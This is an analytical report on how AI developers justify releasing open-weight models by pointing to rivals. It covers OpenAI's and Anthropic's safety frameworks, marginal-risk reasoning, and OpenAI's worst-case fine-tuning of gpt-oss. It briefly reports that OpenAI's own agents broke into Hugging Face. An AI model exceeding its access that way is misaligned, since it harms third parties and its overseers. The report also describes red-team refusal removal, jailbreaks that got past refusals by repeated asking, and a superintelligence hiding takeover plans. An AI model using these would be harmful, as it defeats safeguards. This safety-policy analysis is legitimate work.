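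Open models seem to have been catching up on hacking, while their lag on Epoch's general index stayed about the same or grew slightly. The studies cover different skills and partly different models, since GLM-5.2 came out after Epoch's May analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on another Epoch test, which measures reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. A developer claiming that a capability is already public would need the lag for that capability, because a general average could be wrong by months in either direction.

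In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. At list prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them too. It did not promise that the next lag would be the same length. The open models it tested matched closed ones from February 2026 and earlier. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

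## How did developers write their rivals' releases into their safety rules?

If a developer withholds a dangerous capability, a rival may still release it, perhaps within months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both planned for this in their safety frameworks, which set out when a rival's conduct can change what the company must do. These rules show each company's reasoning better than remarks made at a launch, because the company wrote them before it had a particular release to defend.

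### OpenAI's four conditions

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to them: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it would create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI promised not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

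OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and it would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

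OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is broader than the announcement in one way. It covers rivals that "develop or release" a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, so a model that nobody outside the rival company has used could be enough to allow an adjustment. But any adjustment applies only to the capability in question. If a rival released a hacking model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could not use that to justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

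R1 would probably not have triggered the clause. It was no more capable overall than o1, and OpenAI wrote in the same document that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI mentioned the growing number of companies building frontier models but did not name DeepSeek, so it is unclear whether R1 helped prompt the clause.

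OpenAI promised to "rigorously confirm" what a rival had done before adjusting its safety rules. That would be easiest with an open-weight model, which OpenAI could test itself. With a closed model, OpenAI would see only what the rival's service allowed, and with an unreleased one it would depend on the rival's reports or on leaks.

Comparing safeguards would be harder still. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, called OpenAI's standard for safeguards on High models "super vague" and said it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. If the standard is that vague, OpenAI will have trouble showing that a rival's safeguards fall below it.

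The promise to stay more protective than the rival also has a weakness, because it ties a company's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company able to build a comparable model. Suppose Alder has adopted OpenAI's clause and its filters stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. Birch then releases a comparable closed model that stops 60. Alder could now go down to 61 and still be more protective. If a third company released a comparable model that stopped 30, Alder could go down to 31.

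If Birch had published its weights, its safeguards would be easy to remove and its figure would be close to zero. Almost any filter on Alder's service would then be more protective. The promise therefore constrains Alder least when a rival publishes weights, and almost the only remaining check is Alder's own judgment that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Alder would have a conflict of interest in making that judgment, because it could lose customers if it decided that the risk would rise.

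Governments and other developers could benefit from the public acknowledgement, because they would learn that OpenAI believed a rival had created a serious danger. OpenAI also promised to share information supporting its claim to be more protective than the rival, but it did not promise to name the rival or let an outsider check the comparison. Without such a check, two companies could each claim to be more careful than the other while both weakened their safeguards.

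An exception that depends on a rival's conduct should end when that conduct changes. OpenAI promised to "keep" its safeguards above the rival's, which implies that it would have to tighten them again if the rival tightened its own. It did not say what it would do if the rival withdrew the model.

### What OpenAI can do without the clause

OpenAI also considers its rivals when it makes ordinary release decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards on a High or Critical model are good enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and public information about their safeguards.

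A rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards as sufficient, without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarize that reasoning. So outsiders could not conclude from the lack of an announcement that rivals had no effect on its safeguards.

Rivals have less influence over OpenAI's thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives a person with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It would still count as High if open-weight models already gave the same help. This fixed baseline avoids the problem that arose with the Llama models, where comparing each release with the previous one made every step look small. For speeding up AI research, OpenAI uses its researchers'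 productivity in 2024 as the baseline.

OpenAI used a similar comparison to decide which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that a danger be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. Because the test excludes frontier AI, a rival's frontier model does not stop a danger from counting as net new. OpenAI said that Meta's framework, published shortly before, helped inform the criteria.

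The clause rests on the claim that stronger safeguards at OpenAI would achieve less once a rival had released a similar model without them, not on the claim that the rival's release had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI would be adjusting its safeguards because the world had become more dangerous. In a footnote on how it assesses threats, it called past releases an important source of information about existing risks, but added that new ones may require significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized." A few months without apparent harm after a rival's release would therefore not be enough to show that such safeguards were unnecessary.

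### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that its system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that if it could not show it had the required safeguards, "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling."

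Rivals could affect Anthropic's rules even under those versions. Anthropic had always warned that it might revise its main commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. In May 2025 it also required tests to show that attackers were very unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". If those tools included rivals' models, every dangerous release by a rival would have made this standard easier to meet.

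Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version lists the measures that Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do. A separate list sets out more demanding measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

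Anthropic also blamed a political climate that put competitiveness ahead of safety, and doubted that one company alone could provide some of the safeguards future models would need. The research organization RAND had said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, gives another justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. This is a reasonable criticism of the old rules, but a company can remove that incentive either by making the consequences milder or by letting someone else decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

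Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when its own evidence was pointing toward more danger, and none of these reasons was that its models had turned out less dangerous than it feared. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of changes to the policy that it was becoming increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that its models had reached one threshold, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

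### What Anthropic still promises

The contents page of version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The table summarizes these commitments as they stood in version 3.4 (July 2026). Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic uses this term for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research.

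| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and release as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with highly capable models, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
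| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if it has no clear lead and at least one competitor has weak safeguards, even if all the others have strong ones. A developer that published the weights of a highly capable model might well be that competitor.

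In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. By July it said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, which is harder for outsiders to hold it to than a promise to pause.

The policy is firmer about the dangers Anthropic already faces. The company plans to maintain or improve its current protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. These protections include filters on conversations, controls on access and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Anthropic's plan has no exception like OpenAI's clause, which could permit weaker protection in this area after a rival's release. For new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so rivals' later releases do not change the threshold.

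Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to a danger that other developers have already created. If it relies partly on this argument and believes the industry-wide risk is high, its regular Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors. The report must also explain how the comparison affected Anthropic's assessment, discuss any benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

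Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve these reports. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve. This is a stronger check than OpenAI placed on its clause, though all the approvers are still part of Anthropic's governance.

Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to total risk. A company that keeps this promise cannot easily claim that its model is safe just because releasing it adds little risk.

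As of July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen". It had therefore changed its rules in response to what rivals might do, much as Zuckerberg had defended publishing Llama 3.1 by pointing to a theft that might happen. Writing exceptions early has an advantage, because a company that writes them under competitive pressure has more reason to make them generous. But Anthropic also gave up a firm promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage to any rival.

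### The critics, and the case against acting alone

OpenAI's clause drew criticism immediately. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signaling that none of its statements on safety were fixed and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who welcomed the publication of such frameworks, worried more generally that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting close to posing it.

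Goldman and Kahn read the update to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover models with Critical capability, but it also requires that the rival lacked comparable safeguards and that OpenAI meet its own conditions.

The clause is weaker evidence for Marcus's view than he suggested. A company that cared only about competition would not need a clause with conditions, because it could rewrite its whole framework whenever a rival got ahead. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, though many of the changes were minor. Announcing the conditions in advance at least lets outsiders compare them with the company's conduct. Marcus was right that OpenAI had not bound itself, since it could change the conditions too.

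Anthropic replies to this kind of criticism that restraint by one company may not make the world safer, because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues in its policy that if a careful company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to promote the public benefit.

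The fact that rivals would carry on is not enough to support the conclusion. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe this year. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from five points to four. It rises above five only if the pause adds more than one point elsewhere. That might happen if customers moved to less careful companies, which then grew faster, or if the company that stopped had been producing safety research that protected everyone. Both effects are possible, but Anthropic did not estimate either.

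Rivals might also slow down if a leading company stopped releasing better models. If Amodei is right about how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, the leader's followers would have less to copy. A pause by a mid-ranked company would have less of this effect.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first one in 2023, and it counts this among the policy's successes. This suggests that a strict policy at one company can influence others. A looser one may therefore encourage them to loosen theirs, and they can now cite Anthropic when they do.

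Most developers probably consider themselves more responsible than their rivals, so each could also use the argument to conclude that the world would be safer if it stayed in the race. Anthropic responds that third parties should decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough, preferably under rules that apply in every country.

### Rules for regulators

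OpenAI later wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless OpenAI adds safeguards that bring the risk down. Its description of how OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable includes no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI does use "insights from other deployed models" when it analyzes risks, so it could still learn from a rival's release how dangerous a capability is.

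OpenAI continued to make its own decisions under the Preparedness Framework, which the document did not replace. Under the framework's public rule, a rival's carelessness might still justify weaker safeguards. The document, which was written for regulators, did not repeat this rule where it explained how much risk the company would accept.

By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's own tests had indicated that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls.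 OpenAI tightened its rules in response to both its internal test results and its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

The clause on rivals also applies to Critical models. But in April 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards such a model would need, so it had no requirements to relax if a rival released one. It promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had decided.

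## When does it matter that a capability is already public?

The exceptions that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote into their rules rest largely on the counterfactual claim that a release adds little harm if people can already get the same capability elsewhere. This is sometimes true, as in the first version of the water-pump example, where Birch had already published a model with the same skill as Alder's. If Alder's model also costs as much to run as Birch's and takes as much expertise to use, keeping it private doesn't make any town safer, and it deprives water companies of a second tool for finding their own flaws and researchers of a model to study. A rule that stopped Alder after letting Birch publish would also penalize Alder for a danger Birch created.

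Marginal risk turns the claim into something people can try to estimate:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A small change in probability can therefore matter when the harm is large. For example, a release that added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic killing ten million people would add 10,000 expected deaths a year.

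People disagree most about the second term, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had held back. Suppose criminals with private copies of a model like Alder's would cause $10 million of damage a month. If Birch has already published an equal model, Alder's release adds no damage. If Birch is certain to publish one in four months, Alder's release today adds $40 million. If there is a 50% chance that Birch will publish in four months and a 50% chance that nobody will for two years, Alder's release adds an expected $140 million over those two years (half of $40 million plus half of $240 million). A developer that calls a capability "already out there" when it only expects the capability to be public soon therefore has a much weaker case.

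### Six steps for assessing a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. The steps are based on threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The table shows how the paper applies them to two threats.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
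|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and the attackers | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | People used Photoshop and later face-swapping tools; one bot produced over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defenses | Defenders run the same tools first, pay people who report flaws, and use several layers of protection | Social media platforms can remove the images |
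| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images, some from models that users had tuned to depict a particular person |
| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against it | Defenders can use AI too, and know their own systems better | Very hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

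Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the first threat and considerable for the second. Nobody could withdraw the weights in either case, so that alone did not determine the marginal risk.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of open models, on dangers from scam emails to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The studies had covered different steps of the analysis, which helps explain why their readers argued so much. One had shown that open models could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues called the studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong. An incomplete study also cannot show that a release was harmless, so developers could take little reassurance from this finding.

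The low rating for software flaws also applied to the models of early 2024. By 2026 AISI had found open-weight models that could complete much of an attack on a simulated company network. The six steps still work, but someone would have to repeat them with the newer models, starting with the assumption that defenders have the better tools.

### How the US government used the idea

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The NTIA wrote it and received 332 public comments. Many of them, including those from Meta and the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommended analyzing marginal risk. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) took this approach, partly to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with similar risks and benefits.

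The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with public weights than with private ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, other technologies and smaller AI models. It also had to come from future releases, beyond what people could already download. A risk that did not meet all three conditions could still be serious. If open and closed models helped forgers equally, for example, the NTIA would not have counted the risk as marginal, but it still wanted someone to manage the risks of both.

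In July 2024, the NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor specific risks by choosing indicators for each, setting thresholds for those indicators, and preparing responses in advance. Officials would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open one matching it. The NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks.

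The NTIA recognized a problem with waiting for evidence. Proof that a capability is dangerous may arrive only after someone has released the weights of a model that has it, when it is too late to restrict that capability. A government that demands strong evidence before it acts will therefore tend to allow the release that supplies the evidence. The NTIA's partial answer was to test the best closed models, because they give an early view of what open models will be able to do.

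In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. The consensus did not settle what to compare each release with.

### A baseline that rises with every release

Suppose developers may publish any model whose dangerous ability is at most 5% greater than that of the best public model. If every release goes up to the limit, the best public ability after n releases is

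Cₙ = C₀ × 1.05ⁿ

where C₀ is the ability at the start. After five releases it has grown by about 28%, and after fifteen it has roughly doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Fifteen developers publishing one model each could do this within a year, and each could truthfully say that it had added only 5%. Bengio and colleagues make the same point in words, warning that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even if each looks acceptable.

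The calculation is about ability, and harm may not grow at the same rate. Harm might hardly change over ten releases and then jump at the eleventh, when amateurs can finish a task they never could before. A regulator who checked only that each release added little ability could miss the one that sharply increased harm.

One solution is to fix the baseline on a specific date. If the regulator compared every model with the original baseline and allowed a total increase of 20%, the first three releases would pass (1.05³ ≈ 1.16) and the fourth would not (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22). OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed dates for some of their thresholds.

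A fixed baseline will sometimes stop releases that add nothing to what is already public. If someone in another country publishes the fourth model anyway, keeping an equal model private denies it to honest users and protects hardly anyone. It therefore makes sense to compare a new model both with what was public on a fixed date, to judge how dangerous its capability is, and with today's public models, to judge how much one more release would add.

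Another solution is a fixed limit that applies even when a model is only slightly more capable than those already public. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with staff of the open-weight developer Zhipu, would suspend the release of any model that crosses certain "red lines", including ones for biology and hacking. Below those lines, they would decide how much to test a model by comparing it with the most capable closed models. A model that surpassed them would get the most intensive tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation.

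The lighter tests for weaker models bring back the problem of the moving baseline. A model well below the frontier of 2028 could be more capable than anything that exists in 2026, so the red lines would have to be good enough to catch it. Tse and colleagues would also let the acceptable level of risk depend on how well society can withstand misuse. That seems right, since better screening of DNA orders or faster repair of software makes the same model less dangerous, while a rival's release does not.

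OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models before releasing it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call the basis for that release decision "a moving target". Within weeks of the release, when gpt-oss was already part of the baseline, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

### Public, but behind safeguards

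A capability can be available to ordinary users of a closed model but out of reach for criminals, who have to get past the model's filters without the developer noticing. In DeepSeek's own tests, jailbreaks worked far more often on R1 without its filter than on o1. The existence of o1 would therefore have been a poor excuse for publishing R1's weights, even though the two models were about equally good at math.

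Defenders of open weights can reply that the safeguards on closed models fail too. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safer and call for examining how well its safeguards work. If an easy jailbreak reliably unlocked a rival's model, and the rival never banned a user, the capability would in effect be public. But the developer making this argument would need to show that the jailbreak works for the particular capability it wants to release. The rival could also soon block the jailbreak, while the newly published weights would stay public.

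A developer can usually offer a finished model through a service, so it should compare publishing the weights with that option as well as with other companies' models. Kapoor and colleagues allow for hypothetical baselines of this kind. Customers of the service would get most of the model's abilities, but not the privacy and independence that come with having the weights. Against this baseline, the marginal risk of publishing is the extra harm that people could do with the weights but not through the service. A developer that considers only its rivals' models never has to estimate that harm.

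Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They would judge a closed model by how it behaves with its safeguards in place, and an open one by the most a well-resourced group could make it do after fine-tuning.

It also matters which attackers a developer is considering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that developers specify attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. A government's hackers may be able to get what they want from a closed model by using many accounts and a supply of new jailbreaks, while a teenager with a laptop cannot. The counterfactual claim would then be true only for the government's hackers. A developer that doesn't specify the attacker can easily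 apply evidence about one kind to another.

### "Someone else will release it"

When no equal model is public yet, the counterfactual claim depends on a forecast about other companies. Suppose Alder and three rivals each have an equally dangerous model ready, and each rival has an independent 60% chance of publishing its weights this year. The chance that at least one rival publishes is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Alder concludes that its release would add only about 6% of the possible harm, leaving aside how much sooner the harm would start.

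Each rival can do the same calculation and conclude that publishing would add almost no harm. If all four then publish, together they have caused all of it.

The forecast also depends partly on how many companies accept the argument. If the four companies trusted one another enough to lower each rival's chance of publishing to 10%, the chance that at least one of Alder's three rivals would publish would be about 27%, and Alder's release would add about 73% of the harm.

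Alder can fairly answer that it does not control its rivals, and that if it held back alone, it would lose customers for very little gain in safety. But that is a better argument for promising to wait as long as the others also wait than for publishing at once. It also supports a law that covers all four companies. A government with authority over all of them can't argue that someone else will release the model anyway, because it could stop them too. It can still make that argument about companies abroad, unless their governments agree to similar rules. Kapoor and colleagues note that their six steps can help people identify where coordination is needed but cannot bring it about.

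The forecast is more convincing when many companies could build the model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024, which many companies could afford. Far fewer can afford to train a frontier model, so one company's restraint should matter more there, although distillation gives others a cheaper way to catch up.

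### What equal scores can hide

In the example so far, Alder knows exactly how its model compares with Birch's. Real developers have to rely on tests, and two models with the same scores may differ greatly in how much they help a criminal.

Fine-tuning is one reason. A test of the model as released shows little about what it could do after someone removes its refusals and trains it further on, say, virology. According to Tse and colleagues, the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. A large model and a small one that refuse the same requests could therefore differ greatly in dangerous ability once those refusals are gone.

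Price is another. A criminal can afford many more attempts with a cheap model than with an expensive one that has the same score.

A reassuring test result is also harder to interpret than an alarming one. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that its model Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If two models pass the same test, one may still be more dangerous than the other.

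Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. If laboratory work is the hard part, a model that answers more biology questions correctly might not help an attacker much.

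Defenders of open weights can also argue that the weights are hard to use. Tse and colleagues write that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. The hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B supports this point. But the same researchers also explain that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals appeared after its release. Users still need hardware, but they can rent it, and smaller models keep improving.

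### What a delay is worth

If open models stay some months behind closed ones, each new danger should appear first in a model that its developer can monitor and withdraw. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave this as one reason for staying neutral on open weights. He put the lag at about six months, and argued that people would have that time to prepare if closed developers had learned to control their models and open ones were still dangerous.

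His argument about misuse by criminals relied more on how governments behave. He thinks they do little about approaching disasters, then react strongly, even excessively, after the first one. He therefore expects hackers with open models to cause perhaps billions of dollars of damage, and governments to step in after that, well before the internet collapses. He is more worried about biological attacks, but notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups killed nobody. He also expects a small attack to come first and serve as a warning, because AI would make such attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective.

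The median is a weak guide here because most of the expected harm may come from very rare events. If 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills a million people, the median death toll is zero and the average is 10,000. Alexander acknowledges that AI might improve so fast, and attacks might be so rare, that no small attack happens in time. Governments that respond to a small attack also cannot recall the weights that made it possible. They can only restrict later models, so the argument works only if the models already public by then could not enable a much worse attack.

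Six months' warning also helps more against some dangers than others. A software company that learns of a flaw can usually fix it within six months, though many customers will be slow to install the fix. If Amodei is right that defenses against a new virus would take years to put in place, that warning would help much less.

The lag also exists only because the developers of the best models keep their weights private. A company that publishes the weights of a model several months behind the frontier can argue that closed models already gave people warning. It can't use that defense if its model is the most capable in the world at some dangerous task, because nobody would have had that warning before the release.

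A release can add some harm and still be worth making, but the six steps don't include a way to weigh its benefits against its risks. Someone who thinks the greatest danger comes from future AI systems escaping human control might accept more misuse today because outside researchers can use open weights to learn how to control later models. That reason would be weaker if closed developers gave those researchers similar access. It would also be a poor reason to publish a model that could greatly speed up AI research, or copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help, since releasing it could increase the danger the researchers were trying to reduce.

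Tse and colleagues listed the risks that open release makes worse. They left out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that it belonged on the list, and said they would add it if such evidence appeared. Alexander does not think it is safe to wait for a first disaster of this kind. A superintelligent system that planned to take over would try not to alarm anyone until it was ready, so there might be no small early disaster to prompt a government to act.

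## How did OpenAI test the argument before releasing gpt-oss?

When R1 came out, OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. Eleven days later, on 31 January 2025, someone on Reddit asked Altman about releasing weights. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was not its highest priority. Willison (2025) quotes the full answer.

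On 31 March, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months". He said OpenAI would test it under its Preparedness Framework, as it would any other model, and "do extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*.

R1 was probably one of several reasons for OpenAI's plan to release an open model. Industry insiders interviewed for *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) also mentioned customers who wanted to run models on their own machines, and competition with Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks didn't see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek, but thought OpenAI would lose influence among developers if it ignored open models. None of them suggested that OpenAI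 now considered open weights less dangerous. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that open models would spread democratic AI but that the safeguards on closed ones "prevent misuse".

Altman postponed the release twice. In June he said only that the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" (Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). He announced the second delay on 11 July, with the launch due the following week, writing that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests" and review high-risk areas (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

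On 5 August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b, with 21 billion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model performed close to o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model, on the main reasoning benchmarks. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight such chips. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Far more people could therefore use these models without anyone else seeing what they did.

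OpenAI published performance comparisons only between gpt-oss and its own models. It declined to publish comparisons with DeepSeek or Qwen and left those to outsiders, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). But it did compare gpt-oss with both when it tested how dangerous the model was.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that refusal rates measure only the model as released, which attackers can change. More than a year earlier, when it had no open-weight release to defend, OpenAI had similarly told the NTIA that developers should test the ways a malicious group could feasibly modify a model, including by fine-tuning.

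Wallace and his colleagues at OpenAI therefore took the role of a group of attackers with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for a related chip, that would cost about $4 million, so the attackers might spend as much on modifying the model as OpenAI had spent on its final training run.

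The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to almost zero and could be done without losing its general scientific ability. They then used reinforcement learning to make one version, with web access, as capable as they could in biology, and another as capable as they could in hacking. They kept both versions private. They did not do the same for AI research, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far below the High threshold there and they thought some extra training was unlikely to change that. Wallace described the goal as a "rough 'upper bound'" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

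OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out what the company wanted to know:

- Could attackers fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High threshold in biology or hacking?
- Would releasing it significantly advance what open models could do in biology?

OpenAI could answer the question about the threshold without looking at other companies' models. The question about open models concerned marginal risk, so the answer depended on what those companies had published.

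OpenAI presented the comparison with rivals as a further check on a model that had stayed below its High threshold. By this account, a significant advance over rivals could have counted against the release, but the lack of one would not have justified releasing a model above the threshold. This is stricter than the clause OpenAI added to its framework in April, which lets it relax its requirements after a rival's release. OpenAI did not say how large an advance it would have considered significant, or whether a significant advance would have stopped the release.

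### Biology

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a stronger closed model OpenAI had judged below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: R1-0528, Kimi K2 and the reasoning version of Qwen3. The table shows their results on four tests OpenAI ran itself, along with the expert scores it used for comparison.

| Test | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
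|---|---|---|---|
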